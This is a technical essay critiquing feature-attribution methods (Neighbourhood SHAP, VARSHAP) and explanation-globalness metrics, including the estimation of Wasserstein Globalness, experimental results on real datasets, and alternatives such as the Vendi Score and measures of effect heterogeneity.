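In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) show that SHAP's attribution for one patient can change when the model changes only for other patients. They use three artificial groups of patients. In one dataset, the outcome for all three groups is X₁ + 0.2X₂. In a second dataset, it is X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C and unchanged for the other two. For a patient at the centre of group A, where the model behaves the same way in both cases, SHAP's attribution to X₂ was positive in the first case and negative in the second. The sign also changed when they replaced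 the trained neural networks with the exact formulas, so training errors were not the cause.

Gajewski and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that, for piecewise linear models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions for two models that behave identically near the input.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the user wants to know. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the population's average prediction, and a change in group C changes that average. But SHAP would mislead a patient at the centre of group A who wants to know what would happen if her X₂ rose slightly. For her, a small rise in X₂ increases the outcome, whatever happens to group C.

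### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues deal with this by comparing each input mainly with similar ones. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives each member of the population a weight of

exp(−distance²/σ²)

where the distance is from the input being explained and σ is a bandwidth. A small σ restricts the comparison to close neighbours, while a very large one gives ordinary SHAP. Changing σ only changes the weights, so users can try many values without running the model again.

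In one example, a model predicts daily bike rentals, and the day to be explained is unusually hot. SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution, since hot days have more rentals than the average day. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gives it a negative attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues support this change of sign by showing that temperature and rentals have a correlation of 0.47 overall but −0.08 among days of similar temperature. The second correlation is very weak, so the sign of the local effect is less certain than the contrast with SHAP suggests. They report a similar change of sign for house prices in Boston.

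A developer can deliberately hide a model's bias by making it predict differently on hybrid inputs, which often look unlike any real person. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic inputs and from an unrelated column for unrealistic ones. For ten people, ordinary SHAP attributed part of the prediction to the unrelated column, while Neighbourhood SHAP attributed none. Neighbourhood SHAP makes its hybrids from similar people, so they are more realistic and less likely to trigger the switch to the unrelated column.

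Neighbourhood SHAP is more local than SHAP in the data that it draws on, yet it can have a higher globalness score. As the bandwidth shrinks, each input is compared with inputs that are almost the same, and all the attributions approach zero. Suppose the model is f = x and x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. SHAP's attribution is x, and Neighbourhood SHAP's is x × σ²/(σ² + 2). With k = 3, the scores are:

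| Bandwidth σ | Attribution for x = 1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (ordinary SHAP) | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.997 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the explanations keep the same pattern and only get smaller. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that the two methods' scales differ, so they recommend rescaling. Someone who computed Wasserstein Globalness without rescaling would conclude that narrowing the neighbourhood makes the method more global.

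The paper also introduces Smoothed SHAP, which averages the SHAP attributions of nearby inputs without changing the reference population. A larger bandwidth makes these explanations more alike, as in SmoothGrad. With an unlimited bandwidth, every input gets the average of all the SHAP attributions. For the lender this average is (0, 0), so the method scores a perfect 1 without explaining any of the model's predictions.

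### VARSHAP

Gajewski and colleagues replace the population altogether. Their method, VARSHAP, adds Gaussian noise to the input's own features and measures how much the model's output varies. It then fixes one feature at its true value and records how much the variance falls. A feature that matters near this input causes a large fall. As in SHAP, the method averages over the orders in which one can fix the features:

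attribution to feature j = weighted sum over S of [Var(S and j fixed) − Var(S fixed)]

Here S ranges over the sets of other features, and the weights are the Shapley weights. The attributions are usually negative because fixing a feature usually reduces the variance.

In the test with three groups of patients, VARSHAP and LIME gave much more consistent explanations than SHAP when group C changed. In a second test, the outcome was |X₁ + X₂| and a third feature had no effect. LIME gave that third feature substantial importance, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none.

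Local noise can make explanations more alike. For the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂, with noise of variance 1 on each feature, VARSHAP gives (−4, −1) for every input, so it is as global as the gradient. For the lender, VARSHAP with the same noise gives two distinct explanations, (−4, −0.75) for A and C and (−4, −0.07) for B and D, while SHAP gives four.

VARSHAP also has drawbacks. It treats rises and falls in the output alike, so an applicant would learn that debt matters but not whether it helps or hurts her. Its attributions are in squared units of output, so using the same radius for VARSHAP and SHAP is arbitrary. It also still depends partly on the population, because Gajewski and colleagues set the amount of noise for each feature in proportion to that feature's variance in the training data. If distant patients became more varied, the noise would grow and the explanations could change.

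Gajewski and colleagues also ranked VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME on nine kinds of evaluation metric, using models for handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, where lower is better. SHAP averaged 3.74 when it used the data as its reference and 4.86 when it used zeros. Changing SHAP's reference from zeros to the data thus improved its average rank by 1.12, while replacing that version of SHAP with the best versions of VARSHAP improved the rank by only another 0.35.

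The faithfulness metrics also depend on a reference, because masked values must be replaced with something. Gajewski and colleagues used two versions of each metric, one of which turns masked features black. On faithfulness correlation, SHAP with the data as its reference had an average rank of 2.13 and SHAP with zeros had 5.63. When masked features turned black, the ranks were 6.63 and 3.75. The order of the two also reversed on the other two faithfulness metrics. This matters when globalness is used as a tie-breaker, because two explainers may be tied in faithfulness under one way of masking and differ widely under another.

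## Estimating the score, and what the experiments found

The lender's scores came from formulas that exist only for very simple explanation distributions. For a real model, one has to estimate the score from a sample of explanations. When there are many features, the only practical estimates measure something slightly different from the score as defined.

### The algorithm

Hill and colleagues compute the score for one explainer as follows:

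1. Draw N inputs from the dataset and run the explainer on each.
2. If the explanations are attributions, subtract their average from each one.
3. Draw random points from the baseline distribution, using the same radius k for all the explainers under comparison.
4. Find the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of points.
5. Divide by the distance for a constant explanation.

The timing test used 1,000 explanations and 10,000 baseline points, so an exact transport plan would have ten million entries. The transport step took the same time regardless of the model's architecture because it uses only the finished explanations. Producing those explanations can take longer. Each smoothed explanation averages over 500 noisy copies of the input, so 1,000 of them need 500,000 gradient computations.

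### How many explanations are enough

Let G be the true distance and Ĝ the estimate from N explanations and N baseline points. Hill and colleagues give this bound on the average error:

E|Ĝ − G| ≤ A × N^(−1/d) + B × (N^(−p/d) + N^(−(q−p)/q))

Here d is the number of features, and A and B depend on the average q-th power of the explanations' lengths, where q is any sufficiently large number. The first term shrinks most slowly, so it dominates when N is large. Halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 32 times as many with five features, about 1,000 times with ten, and about 18 million billion times with the 54 features of the Divorce survey data.

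The bound requires p to be less than d/2. All the experiments use p = 2, which requires at least five features, so the bound doesn't cover the two-feature synthetic data described below. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) proves the theorem that the bound builds on for any number of features. With two or three features and p = 2, the theorem guarantees an error of order N^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many samples.

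The published bound also has two mistakes, though correcting them doesn't change the overall rate. First, Fournier and Guillin bound the p-th power of the distance, but Hill and colleagues apply the result to the distance itself. Second, A depends on the size of the explanations when it should depend on the size of the baseline's ball. For a constant explanation, every centred attribution is zero, so A and B are zero and the bound implies a perfect estimate, but the estimate actually varies with the random draw of baseline points.

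This upper bound is pessimistic for some explainers. Fournier and Guillin show that a sample from a distribution with only two values approaches that distribution at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of features, but that the slow rate is unavoidable for a uniform distribution over a cube. The score is therefore easy to estimate for nearly global explainers and very hard to estimate for fully local ones.

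A calculation for 28 × 28 images shows how hard it is to estimate the score. Suppose an explainer's attributions are uniform over the ball, so that its true score is 0. Given 1,000 of its explanations, an exact solver would return a normalised score of at least 1.33, which is higher than the score of a constant explanation. This happens because nearly all the mass of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. A constant explanation, at the centre, is therefore about k from every baseline point, while the nearest of 1,000 scattered explanations is typically about 1.33k away. Using more baseline points wouldn't help, and bringing the score below 1 would take roughly 10^50 explanations.

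### Slicing

Hill and colleagues avoid this problem with the sliced Wasserstein distance. They project both sets of points onto a random line through the origin, compute the Wasserstein distance along that line, and repeat this for many lines. For p = 2, the result is the square root of the average squared distance.

Transport along a line can be computed by sorting, without a search. If both sets have n points, one sorts each set, pairs the points in order, and averages the squared gaps. According to *Sliced-Wasserstein Distances and Flows on Cartan-Hadamard Manifolds* (2024), the computing time for L lines grows as L × n log n, plus the time needed for the projections.

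The bigger gain is in the number of samples needed. In *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) prove that for two different distributions in a bounded region, the error shrinks as N^(−1/2) regardless of the number of features, so four times as many samples halve it. In the 784-dimensional example, the sliced score of the fully local explainer would be under 0.1, close to the correct value of 0.

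However, slicing isn't just a faster way to the same number. Take two equally common explanations at a distance a on either side of the centre of a disc, and write r for a/k. Along a line at angle φ to the pair, the explanations are at ±a cos φ, and the disc's points have a variance of k²/4 and an average absolute value of 4k/(3π). The squared distance along that line is

k²/4 + a² cos² φ − 2a|cos φ| × 4k/(3π)

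Averaging over all angles and dividing by the value for a constant explanation, k²/4, gives

(sliced score)² = 1 + 2r² − 64r/(3π²)

The exact score has 16r/(3π) as its last term instead. The two compare as follows:

| r = a/k | Exact score | Sliced score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.92 |

Slicing prevents two opposite explanations from outscoring a single constant one, but the score still rises as the explanations approach the edge.

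For p = 2, the sliced score is never higher than the exact one. Any transport plan in the full space also gives a plan along each line, and projecting onto a random line divides squared distances by the number of features, on average. So the sliced squared distance is at most the exact squared distance divided by the number of features. For a constant explanation, these two quantities are equal because there is only one possible plan. Both scores are divided by the constant explanation's distance, so the number of features cancels and the sliced score is at most the exact one.

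With many features and varied explanations, the sliced score becomes much simpler. Along a random line, both the explanations and the baseline then look roughly Gaussian, and the score is close to

1 − R/k

where R is the root-mean-square distance of the explanations from their average. This falls steadily as the explanations spread out, so the score probably ranks explainers more sensibly on image data than the exact definition would.

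The score's accuracy also depends on the number of random lines. Hill and colleagues used the software library POT, which defaults to 50 lines in Debian's copy of *sliced.py*, and their paper gives no other number. With 50 lines, the score of 0.92 in the table has a standard error of about 0.035. Nietert and colleagues found that this kind of error can shrink as the number of features grows, as long as the variation isn't concentrated in a few directions. Using several hundred lines takes little compute and reduces the error whether or not that condition holds.

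### Entropic regularisation

Slicing works with Euclidean distance. For other distances, such as the Kendall tau distance between rankings, Hill and colleagues suggest entropic regularisation. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, introduced machine-learning researchers to this method, which adds a penalty to the transport problem:

minimise (average cost of the plan) + λ Σ rᵢⱼ log rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the mass that the plan moves from explanation i to baseline point j. The penalty favours plans that spread each explanation's mass over many destinations. Repeatedly rescaling the plan's rows and columns then finds the solution, and Cuturi reported that this was several orders of magnitude faster than standard solvers.

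Regularisation biases the score. *Debiaser Beware* (2022) points out that the regularised cost of moving a distribution onto itself isn't zero. An explainer that matches the baseline exactly therefore no longer scores 0, which breaks property P4.

The size of the bias depends on λ. Suppose an explainer selects its single feature for half the inputs, as the baseline does. The best plan moves no mass, but the regularised plan swaps a share 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)) of the mass between 0 and 1. This share is negligible when λ = 0.1 but rises to 0.27 when λ = 1. A constant selection is at distance 0.5 from the baseline when p = 1, so with λ = 1 the normalised score is 0.27/0.5 = 0.54 instead of 0.

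As λ grows without limit, the plan stops depending on distance and pairs every explanation equally with every baseline point, so every selection explainer scores 1. The result is worse for attributions with p = 2, because the average squared distance becomes R² plus a constant and the most scattered explainer scores highest. Users should therefore lower λ until the scores stop changing.

There is also a standard correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each distribution's regularised cost of moving onto itself:

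S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½ OT(P, P) − ½ OT(Q, Q)

OT is the regularised cost. The corrected quantity is zero only when P and Q are the same, so it restores P4. Hill and colleagues describe only the uncorrected version.

### Faithfulness and globalness on real data

In their main experiment, Hill and colleagues compared globalness with inclusion AUC, exclusion AUC and infidelity, the faithfulness metrics described earlier. They used five real datasets:

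| Dataset | Inputs | Features | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 170 survey responses | 54 | Small fully connected network |
| NHANES | Health data on 3,329 patients | 27 | TabNet |
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits | 784 | Small convolutional network |
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 colour photographs | 3,072 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet200 | Colour photographs in 200 classes | 150,528 | ResNet-50 |

The explainers included gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, SAGE and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. The experiments also used SmoothGrad to smooth saliency, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with noise levels σ of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10.

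Globalness rose with σ for all three smoothed methods and came close to 1 at the highest noise levels. The relation to faithfulness depended on the dataset. On Divorce, more global explainers such as SAGE generally had better infidelity and exclusion AUC. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet200, less global explainers did better, notably saliency and guided backpropagation with σ = 1. But the least global ones, unsmoothed saliency and Integrated Gradients, did relatively badly there, so explainers with intermediate globalness did best. Results were similar on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

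A σ of 1 may have worked well simply because moderate smoothing removes noise from the gradient, and the higher globalness may be a side effect. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Hill and colleagues scaled their data to a standard deviation of 1, and the range in typical photographs is about four standard deviations, so the recommended σ would be 0.4 to 0.8. Of the four settings, 1 is the closest to this recommendation.

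The infidelity results need particular care because the metric uses the size and sign of attributions. Saliency drops the gradient's sign here, so it would predict that more debt raises the score of the lender's applicant A. SAGE's attributions aren't predictions of changes in the model's output.

### The tie on MNIST

A tie-breaker is most clearly useful on MNIST, where DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad with σ = 1 all had an inclusion AUC between 98.1 and 98.2. Hill and colleagues would choose SmoothGrad because it was the most global of the four.

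How close this tie is depends on the measurement error, which was estimated by resampling the data 50 times (bootstrapping) and finding how much each result varied. The table gives the range of standard errors across explainers.

| Dataset | Globalness | Inclusion AUC | Exclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 0 to 0.011 | 0.40 to 1.84 | 2.64 to 4.22 |
| MNIST | 0 to 0.009 | 0.18 to 1.39 | 1.85 to 3.90 |
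| CIFAR10 | 0 to 0.006 | 2.05 to 3.49 | 2.07 to 2.79 |

On NHANES, the standard error for globalness was at most 0.014, except for guided backpropagation with σ = 10, where it was 0.054. SAGE's standard error was 0 on every dataset because its explanations never vary. There are no standard errors for infidelity or for ImageNet200.

On MNIST, the inclusion AUCs of the four tied methods had standard errors of about 0.2, except for SmoothGrad's, which was 0.5. If the errors are independent, SmoothGrad could easily be a point better or worse than the others. On CIFAR10, two explainers would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Comparing them on the same images would make smaller differences detectable, but the published figures don't include paired comparisons.

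Globalness, by contrast, has very small standard errors, so it will nearly always separate two explainers. A user who treats explainers as tied when their faithfulness scores are statistically indistinguishable would therefore often use globalness to choose between methods that aren't equally faithful. The small errors also don't show that the globalness scores are right, because bootstrapping measures how much a result varies between samples. It can't detect a poor choice of radius or the difference between the sliced and exact scores.

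### When the correct explanations are known

In most datasets, nobody knows the correct explanation. To get around this, Hill and colleagues built Jagged Boundary, the two-cluster synthetic dataset mentioned earlier. In this dataset, the correct explanation for a point is whichever of the two features separates the classes in its cluster.

They then made the boundaries between classes increasingly jagged by copying labels between neighbouring points, and retrained the network each time. They counted an explainer as correct at a point if it gave the correct feature the largest attribution, ignoring sign. They repeated this for 50 random perturbations and compared each explainer's globalness with that of the correct explanations. Integrated Gradients came closest to the correct globalness and was the most accurate.

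SAGE did badly, since a single explanation can't be right for more than half the points when the clusters are equally large.

Balanced clusters don't spread two explanations evenly over the space of possible explanations, although Hill and colleagues say that the correct explanations have low globalness because balance should make explanations uniformly distributed. Written as selections, (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.58 for p = 2. Written as attributions, they have a sliced score of 0.69 with k = 1. Balance gives the lowest score that these two explanations can have together, but that score is still well above 0.

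This experiment also tests whether explainers recover the pattern in the data, which is not quite the same as being faithful to the model. When the boundary is jagged, a network may use both features near it, and an explainer that correctly reports this can score lower as a result.

Matching the correct globalness doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. An explainer that picked the wrong feature in both clusters would have the same globalness as the correct explanations but an accuracy of zero. The result is therefore useful mainly as a warning that an explainer can be too global for its data. Users can't calculate a target globalness from it without already knowing the correct explanations.

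### Adding classes one at a time

The last main experiment tested whether the score falls when explanations become more varied. Hill and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet200, and grouped the explanations by class. They scored a single class, then added the others step by step.

The score generally fell as classes were added. It fell most for saliency, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, which already had low scores. Guided backpropagation with σ = 10 changed very little, and SAGE stayed at 1. The experiment on the full ImageNet showed the same decline.

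This is the desired behaviour, but two other things change along with the variety of the images. Each explanation concerns the network's output for the image's own class, so adding a class also adds a function to explain. For example, a linear classifier has one gradient for each class, so the gradient would score 1 on images of any single class and less than 1 on a mixture, even though the explanations don't vary within a class.

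The number of explanations also grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 images from 200 classes, there are about five per class, and centring five explanations on their own average understates their true variance by a fifth. This makes the score for the first few classes too high, so some of the later decline on ImageNet200 would occur even if every class had the same explanation distribution. On MNIST and CIFAR10, with about 100 images per class, the effect is negligible. Keeping the number of images fixed while adding classes would remove this bias.

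### Whether to prefer the more global explainer

A user can raise globalness almost at will by smoothing more heavily, whatever the model does. This is a practical weakness in Hill and colleagues' advice to use globalness as a tie-breaker.

For the model f = sin x₁ + sin x₂, with inputs spread evenly over many cycles, the gradient is (cos x₁, cos x₂), so each feature's effect varies from −1 to 1. SmoothGrad multiplies both components by e^(−σ²/2). With σ = 10 this factor is about 10^(−22), so every explanation is practically (0, 0) and a user would conclude that neither feature matters. The score is 1 if k comes from the plain gradient.

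Inclusion and exclusion AUC can't detect this, because multiplying both components by the same number leaves the order of the features unchanged. If one computes the averages exactly, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with σ = 10 are perfectly tied on both metrics. The advice would then select the explanation that contains almost nothing. (With only 500 noisy copies, the averages would consist mostly of sampling error, so the order would become random and the tie would break.)

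The plain gradient would again score best on infidelity if the test changes are small. If they span many cycles, the gradient's predictions become very wrong and an explanation of zero scores best. So the advice depends heavily on the faithfulness metric, and a tie on a single ranking metric isn't enough to justify it.

I think the advice is reasonable within a single method, where someone choosing between noise levels could take the most global setting that performs as well as the others on several metrics, including one that uses the size of attributions. Differences in globalness between methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on MNIST, may come from the methods' units or from what they measure. The most global explainer also did badly on Jagged Boundary, which counts against maximising globalness in general.

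### Evidence that is still missing

There are no user tests, and as of December 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication, although Hill and colleagues released their code.

Their experiments also didn't include language models, and later evaluations in that area measure each explanation separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses Bhatt's entropy measure, calculated within each explanation and then averaged over the dataset. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents containing text and images, uses three complexity metrics that also describe one explanation at a time. An explainer could highlight the same feature for every input or a different one each time and get the same result on measures like these.

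Wasserstein Globalness would need to be adapted for text because it compares attributions feature by feature. The fifth word of one sentence doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, and sentences differ in length. *DocXEval* adds up attributions over groups of features. If every input had the same groups, such as the question, the document's text and its images, one could calculate globalness over those groups. The score would then show whether a model's reliance on each source varies between inputs, but not whether the important words vary.

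## Other ways to measure how much explanations vary

Most of the wrong rankings in the earlier sections came from the baseline distribution. The measures below compare explanations only with one another, so nobody has to decide what a fully local explainer looks like.

### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest of these measures is the average distance D between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs, used earlier as a check on Wasserstein Globalness. If explanation xᵢ has probability pᵢ, then

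D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The earlier score 1/(1 + D) has every property on Hill and colleagues' list except P4, the baseline property, as long as the explanations lie in a bounded region. Three of the properties follow directly from the formula: the score is never negative, it does not change under maps that preserve distances, and it reaches 1 only when all explanations are identical. The score is also continuous, because D is the average of a bounded, continuous function.

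Convexity (P3) takes more work. Suppose a share λ of the inputs has explanation distribution P and the rest have Q, and let D(P, Q) be the average distance between an explanation from P and one from Q. Then

D(pooled) = λD(P) + (1 − λ)D(Q) + λ(1 − λ) × [2D(P, Q) − D(P) − D(Q)]

With one feature, the bracket equals twice the area under (F − G)², where F and G are the two cumulative distribution functions, so it can't be negative. With several features, Euclidean distance is proportional to the average distance along a random line, so the bracket is proportional to an average of one-feature brackets and can't be negative either. The Hamming and Kendall tau distances are sums of single disagreements, so the same argument applies. Pooling therefore never brings D below the weighted average of the parts' D values. Since 1/(1 + D) is a decreasing, convex function of D, the pooled score never exceeds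 the weighted average of the parts' scores.

Within each of the lender's two branches, every applicant has the same gradient, so D(P) and D(Q) are 0. The branches' explanations are 1 apart, so the bracket is 2 and D for all applicants is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Not every distance works. For example, if the distance between two attributions is the largest difference in any single feature, two groups of explanations over five features can have average distances of 1 and 1.33 but a pooled average of only 1.08.

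D needs no radius or centring. Its sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/2) however many features there are, so it avoids the problem that made the exact Wasserstein score unusable for images. But D is in the units of the attributions, so comparing different methods is still awkward. Dividing D by twice the average length of the explanations gives a number between 0 and 1, which stays the same if all of one method's attributions are multiplied by ten. The lender's gradient then gets 0.12 and Integrated Gradients 0.54. However, adding a constant to every attribution now changes the result, which P6 forbids.

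### Two verdicts on opposite explanations

Suppose attributions lie between −1 and 1. An explainer that returns −1 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half has a mean pairwise distance of D = 1, the largest value possible on that interval, so it counts as local as possible by this measure. An explainer whose attributions are spread evenly over the interval has D = 2/3. With a baseline radius of 1, Wasserstein Globalness gives the first explainer the highest possible score and the second a score of zero.

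Each result depends on how the measure defines variety. Mean pairwise distance defines it as how much two people's explanations typically differ, and that difference is largest between explanations at opposite extremes. Wasserstein Globalness defines it as how evenly the explanations fill the available space, and explanations concentrated at two points fill very little of it.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova favor diversity measures that reward filling the space. They place 16 points in a unit square and find that the average distance between points is greatest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner. Points spread across the square average 0.71, although most people would call that arrangement more diverse. Their view is clearly right for search results or candidate molecules, where the aim is to cover the possibilities.

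For explanations it is less clear. Hill and colleagues write that a more global explainer "generates fewer distinct explanations", or more similar ones. The opposite pair has few explanations, but they aren't similar at all. A loan officer who has to memorise the explanations would find the pair easier than the even spread, but she would hardly call it as global as a single explanation for everybody. The Wasserstein measure also rates the pair as less global than a single explanation.

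The volume measure of Ban and colleagues gives evenly spread explanations a higher score than the opposite pair. With one feature, it equals 1 plus Δ/√(Δ² + 4σ²) for each gap Δ between neighbouring explanations. With σ = 1, a constant explanation counts as 1, the opposite pair as 1.71 and five evenly spaced explanations as 1.97, which is a sensible order. The measure's drawback, described earlier, is that it ignores how often each explanation occurs.

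### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a way to count explanations that allows for both similarity and frequency. The user chooses a similarity function k that gives identical items a similarity of 1. For n items, one fills an n × n matrix K with all the pairwise similarities, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. They are never negative, provided the similarity function is positive semidefinite (a technical condition that the common choices meet), and they add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy:

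Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 if all the items are identical and n if no two are at all similar.

With two equally common explanations of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. At s = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is exp(0.562), or 1.75. The score also depends on how common each explanation is. If one applicant in a million gets a completely different explanation from the rest, the score is only 1.00001.

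The Vendi Score also separates the cases in the example that Hill and colleagues used against entropy, which their own score failed to separate. In the table, the similarity of two selections is the share of features that they mark the same way.

| Explanations | Wasserstein Globalness, p = 1 | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) every time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1), half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
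| (0, 0) and (1, 1), half each | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| All four, a quarter each | 0 | 1 | 2.83 |

Only the last column puts all four rows in order. Mean pairwise distance can't distinguish the bottom two rows because the average Hamming distance depends only on how often each feature is marked relevant, not on which features are marked together. Friedman and Dieng criticize average dissimilarity in general for the same reason.

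### Choosing the similarity function

For attributions, a natural choice is Gaussian similarity, exp(−d²/h²), where d is the Euclidean distance and h is a bandwidth that sets how far apart two explanations must be to count as different. The bandwidth partly fills the role of the baseline radius, and its value is also somewhat arbitrary. Within each row of the table, all explanations are equally common.

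| Explanations | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi, h = 0.1 | Vendi, h = 1 | Vendi, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's gradient (two) | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.03 |
| Lender's Integrated Gradients (four) | 2.28 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 1.34 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Five evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.76 | 1.06 |

The lender's two methods are ranked correctly at every bandwidth, but the order of the last two rows depends on the bandwidth. With a narrow one, the measure counts distinct explanations, so the five evenly spaced explanations score as more varied than the opposite pair. The opposite pair scores higher when the bandwidth is very wide, because the measure then ranks explainers by their variance. The disagreement about opposite explanations remains, but it now depends on a setting that the user can see and report.

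Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, can make the Vendi Score misleading when explanations oppose each other. The explanations (2, −1) and (−2, 1) contradict each other on both features and have a cosine similarity of −1. The eigenvalues are then 0 and 1, so the Vendi Score is 1, the same as for identical explanations. Wasserstein Globalness has the same problem at the edge of its ball. Adding 1 to the cosine similarity and halving the result fixes the Vendi Score, because opposite explanations then have similarity 0 and count as two.

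The entropy in the formula is one choice from a family. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, add an order q:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Lower orders give rare items more weight. Suppose 99 per cent of applicants get one explanation and 1 per cent get a completely dissimilar one. The score is 1.72 at q = 0.1, 1.06 at q = 1 and 1.02 at q = 2. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Those would suit an auditor looking for the few applicants to whom the model applies a different rule. A higher order seems better for measuring globalness in the usual sense.

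Order 2 is especially convenient because the score can be computed without finding the eigenvalues. The sum of their squares equals the average squared similarity of two randomly chosen explanations, and the order-2 score is 1 divided by that average. The average ranges from just above 0 to exactly 1, so it can be used as a globalness score without rescaling. Subtracting it from 1 gives a mean pairwise distance, with a distance that levels off once two explanations are a few bandwidths apart.

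The next table checks three scores, assuming Gaussian similarity and explanations in a bounded region.

| Property | 1/(1 + D) | 1/Vendi Score | Average squared similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Non-negativity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| P2 Continuity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| P3 Convexity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| P4 Fully local | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| P5 Fully global | Holds | Holds | Holds |
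| P6 Selective invariance | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Monotonicity (not on the list) | Holds | Fails | Holds |

The Vendi Score meets P3 because it uses von Neumann entropy, and the von Neumann entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts. P4 fails in all three columns because no explainer scores exactly zero.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that monotonicity fails for three points on a circle, compared by cosine similarity. Moving one point further from the other two lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916. The score can also fall with Gaussian similarity, but the drop can be tiny. For example, suppose h = 1 and two outer explanations each stay at distance 1 from a middle one. Increasing the distance between the outer two from 1.63 to 2 lowers the score from 2.734 to 2.731. I wouldn't reject the measure over such a small drop.

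### How these scores behave in tests

In October 2026, Su and colleagues published a benchmark of 21 diversity measures. They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets in which only one thing changed: the number of groups, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how far apart the groups were. They checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Some datasets contained simulated vectors, and others contained Wikipedia sentences that a language model had turned into vectors.

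Mean pairwise distance did well on the simulated vectors, but its average correlation with the true order fell by about half on real text. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a graph, was the best measure overall. Its correlation on text was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

Part of the reason is that D levels off as the number of groups grows. With m equally common groups, each at distance 1 from all the others, D is 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 groups to 50 raises D only from 0.90 to 0.98, so a little noise can hide the difference. The same change raises the Vendi Score from 10 to 50 if the groups are completely dissimilar.

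The advice may not apply to explanations. The benchmark used vectors with hundreds of dimensions and between 10 and 50 groups, but the hard question for globalness is often whether an explainer gives one explanation or three. D is quite sensitive to that difference, rising from 0 to 0.67. No published study appears to have applied the Vendi Score to feature attributions, and the benchmark doesn't include any attributions, so it is unknown how these scores would rank real explainers.

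### Heterogeneity of feature effects

All the scores so far give one number for the whole explanation, so they don't show which feature's effect varies or for which inputs. Research on feature effects addresses this because people often summarise a model by each feature's average effect, which can be badly misleading.

Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 and all four inputs are equally common. The slope for x₁ is x₂, so it is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. Changing x₁ always reverses the output's sign, but the average slope is 0, which suggests that x₁ doesn't matter. The slope's variance is 1, which is a sign that the average is misleading. Researchers call this variance, or its square root, the heterogeneity of the feature's effect, and use "aggregation bias" for the misleading average.

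Heterogeneity isn't just the variance of the explanations for one feature. The lender's gradient gives debt −1 for half the applicants and 0 for the other half, a variance of 0.25. But anyone who knows an applicant's debt knows its slope, so a single curve of score against debt describes the effect exactly for everybody. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the variance among inputs that have the same value of the feature. By that definition debt has no heterogeneity, and neither does any feature that doesn't interact with others. The total variance splits into two parts:

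variance of the slope = variance of the average slope along the curve + average heterogeneity

All of the 0.25 for the lender's debt is in the first part, while all of the variance for x₁ × x₂ is in the second. A globalness score adds the two parts, so it penalises the gradient for a bend in a curve that a reader could easily understand. Heterogeneity depends on which input each explanation belongs to, so one can't compute it from the explanation distribution alone, and the six properties don't apply to it.

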